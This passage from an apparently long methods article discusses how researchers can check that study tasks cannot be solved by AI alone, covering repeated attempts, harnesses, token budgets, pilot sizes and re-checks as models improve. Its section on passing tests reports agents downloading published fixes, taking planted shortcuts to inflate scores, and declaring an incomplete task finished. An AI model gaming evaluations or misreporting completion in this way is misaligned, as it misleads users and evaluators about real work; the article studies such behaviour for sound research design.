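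That participant would also have to recognize the right answer among the ten. This is easier when the participant can see the tests or when the answer is easy to check. In an open-ended data analysis, a beginner may not be able to tell which of ten different answers is right, so the model's success rate on a single attempt is the better guide.

The formula also assumes that every task has the same success rate. An average of 5% could mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. Ten attempts would raise the share of tasks solved to 40% in the first case and leave it at 5% in the second. On the 450 CentaurEval tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 0.67% with one attempt and 3.11% with ten. If all the tasks had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved about 6.5%. The successes were therefore probably concentrated in certain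 tasks, but three first-attempt successes are too few to be sure.

It helps to run the model several times on the same version of a task as well as once on many versions. CentaurEval's acceptance rule uses only one attempt at each version. A template could therefore pass with 19 versions that the model never solves and one that it always solves, and any participant who got that one could have the model solve it for them.

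### Why tasks chosen for failure look harder than they are

New templates can pass by luck, just as failed benchmark items can. Suppose a researcher drafts 100 templates, and the model's true success rate on each is 10%. About 39 will pass the 20-version test. The model's recorded success rate on those 39 will average 3.4%, because the test removes every template on which the model succeeded more than once. On new attempts, the model will again solve about 10%.

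Revising rejected templates and testing them again makes it more likely that some will pass by chance, unless the revisions make the tasks harder. A template with a true solve rate of 10% has a 39% chance of passing one test and a 77% chance of passing at least one of three. Researchers should record how many drafts they tested, and how often.

The remedy is to run the model again on the chosen tasks and report only the new results, without using them to choose tasks again. The run on the 450 CentaurEval tasks comes close to this. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 0.33% in the acceptance test and 0.67% in that run, but it succeeded only three times in each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that luck played a large part in the selection.

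Luck can affect the results more where the model succeeds more often. Liu and Han repeated runs with the same model, harness and tasks. Between runs, the outcome changed on a median of 13% of the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, or about six tasks. Total scores changed less, because some tasks went from failure to success and others from success to failure. If a model fails 23 of the 45 tasks and the changes are evenly split, it will solve about three of those 23 in the next run.

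### Failures caused by the wording

All these calculations assume that the attempts were a fair sample of what the model could do for a participant. If every attempt has the same confusing sentence or lacks the same file, 59 failures are hardly more informative than five. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance, which includes choosing prompts, tools and thinking time.

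In an early demonstration, *TaskEval* (previously called HardEval), Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) tested models on small programming problems. They had GPT-4 write 18 descriptions of each problem, with six phrasings at each of three levels of detail. Five models, the strongest of which was GPT-3.5, then tried to solve each problem five times from every description. From the results, Tambon and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, using a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together.

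One task was to check whether a list of numbers is in ascending order. The original description added that the program should return "False" if the list has "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". All five models failed with this description, but across the 18 new descriptions the task's difficulty was only 0.17, among the lowest in its benchmark. Saying that no number may appear "more than twice" was enough to get more correct programs. A researcher who tried only the original wording would have concluded that the models could not do the task.

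GPT-4 had the correct solution when it wrote the more detailed descriptions, and the most detailed ones explain that solution step by step. Some of the low difficulty scores therefore reflect extra help, not just better wording. The sorting example is still convincing because the improved sentence adds no information.

A second task, writing a database query, instead looked easy because its description included a sample of the required output. All five models could write the query from that original description, but without the sample the difficulty was 0.75. A single helpful detail or confusing phrase can change how hard a task looks.

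Some failures came from mistakes in the descriptions. Tambon and colleagues examined 12 tasks on which the models generally did badly and the weaker ones did better than the stronger ones. They found a problem with the description in eight of them. One task was to write a cosine function, but the description didn't mention that existing code already converted degrees to radians. The stronger models included the conversion, so it happened twice.

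Expert judgment is a poor substitute for running the model. Tambon and colleagues asked paid developers to estimate how long 120 of the tasks would take. Agreement between the developers' estimates and the models' difficulty scores was only 0.21 for one benchmark and 0.14 for the other, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The models in that study are very old, and current ones are probably less easily confused by clumsy phrasing. But all 20 versions of a CentaurEval template share the same long-winded style, which a participant can get around by giving the model a clear summary. So researchers should test the model on a few summaries of a task before accepting it, leaving out anything a participant would have to work out.

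### Failures caused by the set-up

An agent can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. Luo and colleagues ran their 450 tasks a second time with a researcher who could repair a short list of faults but was not allowed to help with the reasoning. The researcher could install a library that the project had already listed, run a command in the correct software environment, fix a file permission, change a network port that was in use, or fill in a missing setting.

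These repairs raised Claude Sonnet 4's average share of tests passed from 19.24% to 30.13%. The share of tasks it solved fully rose from 0.67% (3 tasks) to 2.89% (13 tasks). The model still failed most tasks after the repairs, so most of the failures were real. But a participant who knows how to install a library would make the same repairs without thinking, so the higher figure is the fairer measure of what the model can do alone. Luo and colleagues had used the condition without repairs for their acceptance test.

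The harness can cause similar trouble. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as running one harness twice. But some combinations of model and harness did much worse. On a larger set of 445 tasks, one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, 33 of which failed. On the hard tasks, a DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

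Other reports differ on how much the harness matters in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. It also cites differences of up to nearly 48 points elsewhere. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points, most of which could be due to chance. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%.

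Comparisons with repeated runs deserve more weight, because a single run of each harness can't separate the harness's effect from chance. Some of the largest differences may also come from poor connections between harness and benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. For a study of people, the first choice is the harness participants will use. A second harness is useful mainly for catching faults, such as the cut-off responses in OpenCode, that would make a task look harder than it is.

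### Thinking time and retries

Many models have a setting for how much they think before answering. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, tested two models at three settings on 161 tasks, using a measure that requires success in repeated attempts. GPT-5.4 hardly changed, scoring 57.8% at low and 60.2% at high. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3% at low, 34.2% at medium and 55.9% at high. A researcher who had compared only low and medium would have concluded that extra thinking made no difference to Gemini. Similarly, a model that had longer to think solved one of Anthropic's hiring problems. The safe choice is to test the model at the highest setting that participants can use.

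The broadest evidence on retries and token budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. After each answer, a program prompted the model to improve it or try something different, until the model began repeating itself or ran out of tokens. In half of the runs, the program also indicated whether the answer was correct. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, first from repeated submissions and then from token budgets larger than researchers usually allow.

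| Benchmark | Repeated submissions | Larger token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +17.3 | +11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +14.4 | +0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +10.4 | +1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +6.4 | +11.7 |

The figures in the second column aren't directly comparable because the token budgets grew by different amounts. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew almost eighty-fold, while the budget for SWE-Bench Pro started at 16 million tokens, the upper end of normal practice, and didn't quite double. The small gains on software tasks show that 16 million tokens are nearly enough for those tasks, not that budgets are unimportant. Claude Sonnet 4's average of 0.50 million tokens on CentaurEval is close to the bottom of the range that researchers have used for SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 tasks.

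On SWE-Bench Pro, models improved by 12.7 points when they could resubmit their answers, even when the only feedback was a message that their answer had been saved. In a study of people using AI, a participant who knows nothing about programming could produce the same gain by typing "try again". McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, which would overstate the models' performance if they later replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The models didn't do this on SWE-Bench Pro, so a participant who handed in the last answer would get the full gain.

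On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback on whether an answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with that feedback and 12.7 without it. If participants can see whether their work passes, the model should get the same information when it works alone.

A researcher with a fixed budget also has to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. The ten short attempts solved 60.6% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, compared with 41.7% for the long one. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was under 3 points, and the short attempts did better only when the total was at least 23 million tokens. Splitting the budget into many short attempts may therefore underestimate what the model can do on programming tasks.

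The newest of the six models gained less from multiple attempts but often made better use of a large budget, so a budget that was more than enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. All the runs used the same simple harness, and McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what further effort could achieve.

The record of a failed run often shows whether more time would have helped. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on combining clinical evidence, with a limit of 40 messages. The researchers reran the 24 items on which an agent had hit the limit, allowing 80 messages, and concluded that their ranking of the models depended on the budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), some agents did substantially better once the researchers removed a limit of 5 million tokens.

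But another agent in that study stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused. It had opened a data file, ignored a warning that it was seeing only the beginning, and concluded that the file held 49 items when it held millions. It answered those 49 and declared the task complete. A larger token budget wouldn't have helped, but a participant who asked "is that all of it?" might have. Whether a task that produces this failure is suitable depends on what the researcher wants to study. The task rewards checking the model's work, but a small change to the harness, such as a more prominent warning, could prevent the failure.

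### Passing the tests and doing valid work

A model can pass every test without doing the work the tests are meant to measure. In early runs by Liu and Han, in which agents had web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access, which was necessary to compare how well agents repair software.

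In a study of people, if the model solves a task alone by downloading a repair from the web, that is a reason to drop the task or block the network for everyone. Otherwise, a participant's agent with web access can download the same repair, and the participant will get full marks for it. Testing the model offline and then giving participants an agent with web access would be a serious mistake.

Shortcuts are also common in data work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, which let an agent report a better score without building a better model. In one set of runs, a separate model acting as judge found that GPT-5.4 took the shortcut 50.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.1% of the time. In the runs that the judge marked as shortcuts, the gains tended to disappear on fresh data. The judge had seen the fresh-data scores, so this match shows that its labels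 fit the problem but does not independently confirm them.

Automatic tests and expert review can therefore disagree about whether AI can do a task by itself. In the hiring assignment, for example, a test that checks for high accuracy would accept the agent's meaningless score of 0.90. Tests can also wrongly reject an agent's work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 attempts failed because the agent and the grading program used different versions of the same software.

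The study should hold the model to the same standard as its participants. If a program will score the participants' work, any pass by the model counts, even one it gets through a shortcut. If experts will score the work, they should also score the model's submissions, ideally unlabeled and mixed in with the participants', so that knowing which work came from a machine doesn't affect their scores.

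## What pilots with people can and cannot verify

A task that the model fails alone can still be unusable in a study. People may run out of time, all get the same score, or send the AI tool a prompt that the researcher never tried. A pilot, a small trial run of the study, can reveal these problems before the researcher collects the main data. It can also show whether people run into the difficulty that the designer built into the task. Pilots are much weaker evidence that the AI can't do the task by itself, because few people take part and most of them don't try hard to get the AI to do all the work.

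### A hiring task with a missing column

Ma and colleagues built their study around one specific mistake, which makes their data-science assignment a good test case. The assignment comes from a manager who wants a prototype that predicts which employees will leave the company. Participants get a sample of workplace data, with columns such as weekly meeting hours and email hours. They have 30 minutes to produce a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text. The notebook has to recommend a method, run it, show the results and discuss what it would take to use the method in a real product.

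The data have no column recording who left. The task description states this and tells participants that dealing with the gap is part of the task. Eight of the 20 participants still could not say afterwards whether the data contained that column.

Participants used GitHub Copilot's agent mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent's meaningless accuracy of about 0.90 came from one-shot attempts that Ma and colleagues made while designing and piloting the task. The cause was a mistake known as label leakage. In machine learning, the label is whatever a program is supposed to predict, which here is whether an employee left. Leakage means that the program gets to see information that gives the label away. In this task it happens as follows:

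1. The agent looks for a column that records who left and finds none.
2. It invents one with a rule. It might, for example, mark employees as having left if they work long hours in the evening and spend little time with colleagues.
3. It trains a predictor on the invented column, and lets the predictor see evening hours and time with colleagues.
4. The predictor works out the rule from step 2.
5. The agent tests the predictor on some employees it had set aside, and reports a high accuracy.

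Suppose the agent also flips 10% of the invented labels at random to make the data look more natural. A predictor that has learned the rule will match about 90% of the labels. It would score the same 90% even if evening hours had nothing to do with leaving, because the calculation uses no information about who actually left. Testing on employees left out of the training data, the usual protection against a predictor that has only memorized its examples, doesn't help here because the same rule produced their labels.

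Some attempts to prevent leakage fail. For example, an agent may combine several columns into a risk score, derive the label from the score, and then hide the score from the predictor but leave the original columns in. Ma and colleagues gave such notebooks no credit for avoiding leakage. They gave full credit to notebooks that left out the columns that define the label, or that used earlier weeks to predict a label based on later ones. The label is still invented in both of these cases, so they graded separately whether the notebook warned against trusting the results without real records.

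### What the main study confirmed

Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a predictor, and 11 of those 15 notebooks contained label leakage that the participants didn't notice. The mistake seen in the pilot therefore also occurred in the main study, where people could ask the agent whatever they liked for half an hour. This is stronger evidence of real difficulty than the one-shot attempts were.

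The study provides less evidence about the skill that overcomes the difficulty. Only two participants, both data scientists, noticed the leakage or explained that they had avoided it. Four notebooks were free of it, but two of those came from people with little data-science experience who showed no awareness of the problem. The agent may have built those two another way. Ma and colleagues could identify these cases because they asked participants about their notebooks afterwards. A researcher who graded only the notebooks would have credited those two people with a skill they hadn't shown.

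A built-in difficulty can also be too hard to be useful. In two further exercises, participants reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without AI. About 70% of them noticed that the analysis had wrongly excluded people who didn't use the product. Nobody noticed that the notebook discussed the meaning of a negative correlation that was practically zero (−0.005). An error that nobody catches should be a concern even in a small pilot.

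Ma and colleagues concluded that the main task was neither too easy nor too hard because completeness scores ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 50%. But ten people scoring 0% and ten scoring 100% would produce the same range and median, and Ma and colleagues do mention "pronounced floor and ceiling clustering" when describing their statistics. The task clearly separated people, though perhaps less finely than the range suggests. With so few participants, the paper could easily print every score.

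It also matters which participants score highest. The nine who pasted the task description into the agent averaged 82% for completeness, while the five who began by exploring the data and breaking the problem into parts averaged 18%. The first group scored lower on validity, which covers leakage and similar mistakes (51% versus 65%). These groups are tiny, but the completeness gap is large. As with the biology novices' test scores, a ranking by completeness would largely reflect how much people left to the AI.

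One designer's session was close to a test of the model alone. The designer sent only two prompts, one asking for a plan to fulfill the pasted task description and one asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. The resulting notebook scored 100% for completeness but contained label leakage, and the designer could not explain how it worked. Judged by completeness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do the task with almost no help, and it fell short only on the validity score.

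A language model drafted the scores, and two experts checked all 160 and corrected 15. Most of the corrections were to the leakage item, because the model sometimes failed to spot the leakage. If a task depends on a mistake that AI tends to miss, an AI grader may miss it too, and a pilot is a good time to check for this.

### What a better prompt or a newer model might do

Ma and colleagues showed that an agent makes the mistake when given only the task description. They don't report trying a better prompt. An obvious one would add a sentence telling the agent not to give the predictor any column that helped define the label. Even if that sentence fixes the notebook, the task is still a reasonable measure of expertise, since most designers and product managers wouldn't know to write it.

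A general request such as "check this for statistical mistakes" is more worrying because it takes no expertise. If it were enough to remove the leakage, almost anyone could get a valid notebook from the agent. Two participants tried something similar. One had several agents criticize each other's work, and the other was the designer who asked about the requirements. Both ended with complete notebooks, and neither found the leakage. That is a little reassuring, but these were only two sessions, and the designer's question wasn't about mistakes. Researchers could run a dozen general requests several times each for very little money, as part of the elicitation that any test of the model alone requires.

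The result also applies only to the model the researchers tested. A stronger model may notice the circular reasoning without a hint, so the check is no longer valid once participants get access to a better model.

Ma and colleagues claim that a person alone could not finish in 30 minutes either. This is very plausible, but everyone in the study had the agent for this task, so there are no scores from people working alone to compare with.

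### Pilot participants who differ from the real ones

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, studied 16 programmers who are blind or have low vision and use screen readers. They adapted four tasks from earlier studies and a benchmark. Current models solved many published tasks from simple prompts, possibly because their training data included solutions posted online, so Chen and colleagues revised the tasks. Four professional engineers then reviewed them, two per task, to ensure that "advanced LLMs could not solve them in a single attempt".

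The engineers, who were sighted and each had more than five years of experience, also did the tasks with GitHub Copilot. Participants had about an hour for one task, and four people attempted each task.

| Task | Engineers | Requirements that participants met |
|---|---|---|
| Server for a chat program | About 30 minutes | 2 of 2, 1 of 2, 0 of 2, 0 of 2 |
| Client for a chat program | About 30 minutes | 1 of 2, 1 of 2, 0 of 2, 0 of 2 |
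| Data analysis | About 20 minutes | 1 of 2 for all four people |
| Faulty calculator | Most bugs fixed in 40 minutes | 9 of 10, 8 of 10, 6 of 10, 3 of 9 |

Only one of the 16 participants met every requirement. The data-analysis task took the engineers the least time, but none of the four participants who attempted it finished, and all four got the same score. The engineers' times did not predict this result, which would make the task useless in a study that compares people's scores.

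Part of the gap probably comes from the tools. Participants averaged almost 12 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses, and many lost their place when the software moved them to another window. Sighted engineers wouldn't have had those difficulties. These results show why *A tutorial on pilot studies* recommends that pilot participants represent the people the study is about and meet the same entry criteria.

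The unfinished tasks did little harm to this study. Chen and colleagues wanted to watch people prompt an assistant, review its answers and deal with its errors, so the tasks only had to be hard enough to keep the conversation going. They saw plenty of this behavior, and participants sent 8.38 prompts on average.

A study by Balepur and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. They set the 50-minute limit for their web game after a pilot with three PhD students, although 48 of the 59 students they recruited were studying for bachelor's or master's degrees. A pilot with three people can show that the game is feasible in 50 minutes, but it can hardly show that nearly everyone with an agent will get a high score, as happened in the study.

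The pilot for a trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), was better because it covered both conditions. Eight engineers tried the task beforehand, half with AI tools and half without, and the researchers expected it to take between 30 minutes and two and a half hours. Such a pilot can catch a task that people can do comfortably with AI but can't do without it.

Designers who try out their own tasks are the least informative pilot participants. They know where the trap is, so they look there first and finish sooner than anyone else would. When they prompt the AI, they may add a detail that the task description leaves out, which makes the model look better than it is. They may also stop after one failure, because the study depends on the AI failing. It would be better to ask a colleague from outside the project to try to get the AI to do the whole task, and to offer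 a bonus for succeeding.

### One-shot checks and real conversations

One-shot checks made more sense when AI tools answered one request at a time. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) contains an early example. In the study, 17 people used a code editor with an AI assistant, and for about half of them the editor also displayed the values inside the program as it ran. The assistant used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that was old compared with those in the other studies here. Participants could prompt it as they liked in two of the tasks, which were to apply a set of rewriting rules to a piece of text and to draw a chart that combined two kinds of plot.

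Ferdowsi and colleagues state that these tasks "could not be solved with a single interaction with the AI assistant", but do not say how they checked. The assistant offered five pieces of code and could not run or revise them. If all five were wrong, the participant had to fix one or think of a better request. A failed one-shot attempt therefore showed that the participant would have work to do.

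It shows much less with an agent, because models often improve when they can resubmit their answers. The agent users in the web-game study sent 5.8 prompts on average, and the screen-reader users sent more. A check for such a study should therefore include about as many follow-up messages as participants would send. These messages, such as "it doesn't work", should contain no ideas about the task.

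Ferdowsi and colleagues avoided the problem in two other tasks by preparing the AI's answers in advance, so every participant got the same five suggestions. One of these tasks was to find the most frequent pair of neighboring letters in a text, taking the alphabetically first pair in a tie, and none of the five suggestions was fully correct. Three of the nine people without the live display submitted code that handled ties wrongly and believed it was right. The task was therefore difficult in the way intended, and a better model can't change that because participants never use a live model for it. Prepared answers suit studies of how people check AI's work, but they can't be used to study how people ask for it.

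How closely a check imitates real use also depends on what participants do with the task description. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people, most of them data journalists, to write programs that reproduce published newspaper maps. Before the study, the researchers tried the full task description as a prompt and found that it wasn't enough to complete the task. This check imitated real use fairly well, because participants regularly asked GitHub Copilot for a whole map at once.

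With Copilot, which ran GPT-5, nine of the 18 participants finished a map within 30 minutes. With a point-and-click map editor that writes the program for the user, all 18 finished, in a median of 5 minutes and 17 seconds. This comparison, which few studies include, is a useful check on the Copilot result because it shows that the maps were feasible and that participants understood what they had to produce.

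If participants thought they had finished but their map lacked a required feature, the researcher asked them to add it. The model received no such hint in the test beforehand, and might have completed more of the task with one.

Some studies require participants to write their own prompts instead of copying the task description, as in the user study for *MUSE* (2026), a system for steering AI data-science agents. For a study with that rule, the researcher should test the AI with prompts that pilot participants wrote. The researcher can run the opening prompt from each pilot session 20 times to see whether the AI failed because of the task, the prompt or bad luck. With five participants, this gives 100 attempts, but they still cover only five people's ways of asking.

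### Weak prompts make a task look safe

A task can pass a pilot because nobody in the pilot was good at using AI. A few expert users in the main study may then get the agent to finish the whole task in a few minutes. Asking people how good they are may not prevent this. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) required people to write a prompt for a fictional situation before they could take part, partly because earlier research suggested that self-assessments of prompting skill may be inaccurate. A panel of language models scored the prompts, and people needed at least 3 out of 4 to qualify. The panel's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with a human's.

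A researcher could use the same kind of test to find strong prompters for a pilot. But this conflicts with the advice that pilot participants should resemble those in the main study. Typical participants give the best estimate of how long the task takes and how widely scores vary. To find out whether someone can get the AI to do the whole task, the researcher needs unusually skilled people who are trying to make it do so. One small group can't serve both purposes well, so it makes sense to recruit two separate groups.

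### How many people a pilot needs

The calculation for repeated failures by a model also applies to pilot participants, but testing more people is far more expensive than rerunning a model. If none of five participants finds a shortcut (a way to have the AI do the whole task), the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of people would find one, because 0.55⁵ is about 5%.

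| Pilot participants, none of whom finds a shortcut | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of seeing a shortcut that 30% of people would find | Chance of seeing one that 10% would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 66% | 27% |
| 5 | 45% | 83% | 41% |
| 8 | 31% | 94% | 57% |
| 20 | 14% | 99.9% | 88% |
| 59 | 5% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Medical researchers use the same calculation to decide how many people should try out a questionnaire. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* lists the chance of discovering problems of different frequencies, including the 83% in the table. It also puts the chance that five interviews reveal a problem affecting 5% of people at only about 20%. The general formula is

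*n* = ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − π),

where π is the share of people who would run into the problem, γ is the confidence the researcher wants and *n* is the number of people needed. With π = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the answer is 58.4, or 59 people. The survey in *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine* did pilot its questionnaire on that basis.

Fifty-nine people is realistic for an online form but not for two-hour sessions, and the whole study by Ma and colleagues had only 20 participants. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* advises researchers to base a pilot's size on its purpose, not on a general rule. For example, the popular rule of 12 people per group is for estimating how much scores vary. A pilot of five can show that the instructions are confusing or that the time limit is far too short, but it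 can't show that shortcuts are rare.

The main study can supply the missing evidence if the researcher keeps the full logs. For each session, the researcher can score the agent's first complete answer as if the participant had handed it in. If these answers usually fail, people had work to do. If a fifth of them would have passed, the paper should report it, and the researcher can repeat the analysis without those sessions. The logs cover only the tool the researcher provided, and participants may also have used another one.

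### What a fuller report would contain

Most published descriptions of these checks are only a sentence or two long. The table compares what four articles report about the work done before their main studies.

| | Prompt tried | Model tested | Number of attempts | People who tried the tasks beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdowsi and colleagues | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
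| Chen and colleagues | Not given for the revised tasks | "Advanced LLMs" | Not given | Four engineers, with approximate times |
| Ma and colleagues | The task description | Not named for the check | Not given | A pilot of unstated size |
| Ziegler and colleagues | The task description | GPT-5, in both AI tools | Not given | Not given |

None of the four gives the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the model failed once or fifty times. The missing model names matter most for the screen-reader study, because its participants could switch between models in Copilot.

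These omissions are understandable, as each article is mainly about something else and the check was a step in preparing the tasks. But the check supports the claim that participants' scores reflect their own contribution, so it deserves a paragraph and perhaps an appendix. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) already cover model versions and settings, prompt design, records of sessions, and limitations. Researchers could apply the same headings to the check. A fuller report would include:

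- the exact model, tool and settings, the date of the test, and any difference from what participants could use
- every prompt in full, including follow-up messages
- the number of attempts, the time allowed for each, and how many passed under the scoring that participants faced
- what went wrong in the failed attempts
- how many draft tasks the researchers dropped or revised, and why
- who took part in the pilot, how much they knew about the task beforehand, and all of their times and scores
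- any changes to the task after the pilot, and whether anyone tested the model again on the changed version

If pilot participants struggle, researchers will naturally clarify the instructions or add an example, and either change may be enough for the model to solve the task by itself. *A tutorial on pilot studies* advises researchers who want to combine pilot data with the main data to plan this in advance and describe it in the study protocol. Otherwise they could decide whether to combine them after seeing which choice gives the better result.

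Ziegler and colleagues come closest to this standard in a test they added in July 2026, after their study. They name the agent (Claude Code), the model (Opus 4.8) and its effort setting, and they report the time and tokens used for each map. The agent completed two of the three maps from the task description alone, in under 12 minutes each. On the third, it could not view its own map properly and made errors in two layers, and one of the researchers had to guide it with two more prompts. Readers can work out from this which maps would still need a person and what that person would have to notice.

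## Re-checking tasks when new models are released

A check applies only to the models the researcher tried. If someone reused the newspaper maps from the study by Ziegler and colleagues and relied on the original check with GPT-5, a newer agent could do most of the task by itself.

The most detailed record of repeated re-checks comes from hiring. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes how successive Claude models caught up with a test Hume had written for applicants to Anthropic, which makes Claude.

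### Anthropic's hiring test

Hume is a lead on the team that makes Anthropic's software run faster. He wrote the first version of the test in two weeks, and more than 1,000 applicants have taken it since early 2024. They got a program for a simulated chip and tried to make it finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) as possible. The program started out doing one thing at a time, but the chip could do many at once, so applicants gained speed by using more of the chip. They had four hours and could use AI tools. Hume expected a long problem to be hard for AI to solve completely, and he made this one big enough that even strong applicants would not finish everything.

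By May 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet available, more than half of the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, which did better than almost every applicant did in four hours.

To fix this, he found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 there. He also wrote cleaner starting code, added features to the chip, and removed a part that Claude had already solved. The time limit fell to two hours, mainly because four-hour slots were delaying hiring by weeks.

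Version 2 lasted several months. An unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the passing score in under an hour. It stopped there because it concluded that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out further gains. Most people reach the same conclusion. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a trick that got around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human result for that time limit, which was set by someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

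Hume's hint was a single number. If the instructions or a leaderboard gave study participants a target score, they could pass the same hint to the AI without any expertise. A re-check should therefore include any target that participants will see.

Hume based the replacement on a hard problem from his own work, rearranging a table of data on a chip without causing memory delays. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the rearrangement by reorganizing the whole computation. That would not have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. Claude then made progress but did not find the best solution, so the problem looked usable. Hume still had doubts and tried again with a setting that gives the model longer to think, and Claude solved it. He later thought the problem was a poor choice, because engineers have struggled with this kind of rearrangement for years and Claude's training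 data would contain a lot about it.

Hume next replaced the test with a set of puzzles modeled on the studio Zachtronics's programming games, which give players only a few odd instructions to work with. Applicants try to solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, so Hume wrote more. Colleagues who knew the problems less well than he did confirmed that people could still outperform Claude, though Hume doesn't say how many times Claude tried. Early scores agreed well with the quality of applicants' previous work, but he gives no figures. He regrets that the puzzles look much less like the job than the original test did.

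Hume's account ends with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released at least five newer versions of Opus (4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5). That the puzzles were too hard for Opus 4.5 is no reason to expect them to be too hard for the later versions.

Hume also released the original problem to the public, with cycle counts that are comparable with version 2. Lower is better.

| Clock cycles | Model | Conditions |
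|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in a harness built for long runs |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual session in Claude Code; about equal to the best human result in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the long-run harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the long-run harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the long-run harness |
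| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

Opus 4.5's solution from a casual session took 17% fewer cycles than Opus 4's did after many hours, so generous testing of the old model would not have predicted the new model's result. Opus 4.5's results ranged from 1,790 cycles down to 1,363, a drop of 24%, depending on the harness and the time allowed. A re-check in a casual session would have shown the model tied with the best human, while two hours in the other harness put it clearly ahead. The best human solution without a time limit was still well ahead of every figure in the table.

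### How a hiring test differs from a study

An employer's test can stay useful after a model outperforms most applicants, because the employer wants to find the strongest ones. Opus 4 beat most applicants, but Hume could still identify the best. The test would have been unsuitable for a study comparing ordinary programmers one model earlier, when more than half of the applicants would have done better by leaving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

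Employers can also replace a test at any time, because they rarely need an exact comparison between people who applied in March and people who applied in November. Researchers do need exact comparisons between participants. If half of the participants do one set of tasks and the rest do another, differences between the tasks also affect the scores, and the comparison is valid only if the change affects every group equally.

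Hume could test models before their release. Most researchers get a new model on the same day as their participants, so some participants may already have used it in study sessions before the researchers finish re-checking the tasks.

An employer can use less realistic tasks as long as the scores still identify good engineers, but realism is harder to give up for a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about people's ordinary work with AI.

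### How a check ages before publication

A check on a published task is often old by the time readers see it. Luo and colleagues tested the CentaurEval tasks on models available in July 2025, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract describes the tasks as "intractable for standalone LLMs", though the paper itself notes that this depends on the model. Researchers who reuse the tasks from the conference paper start with a check that is about a year old, and a new study then needs several more months for ethics approval, recruitment and sessions.

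Time horizons are one way to estimate how much changes in that time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours.

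If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then in *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

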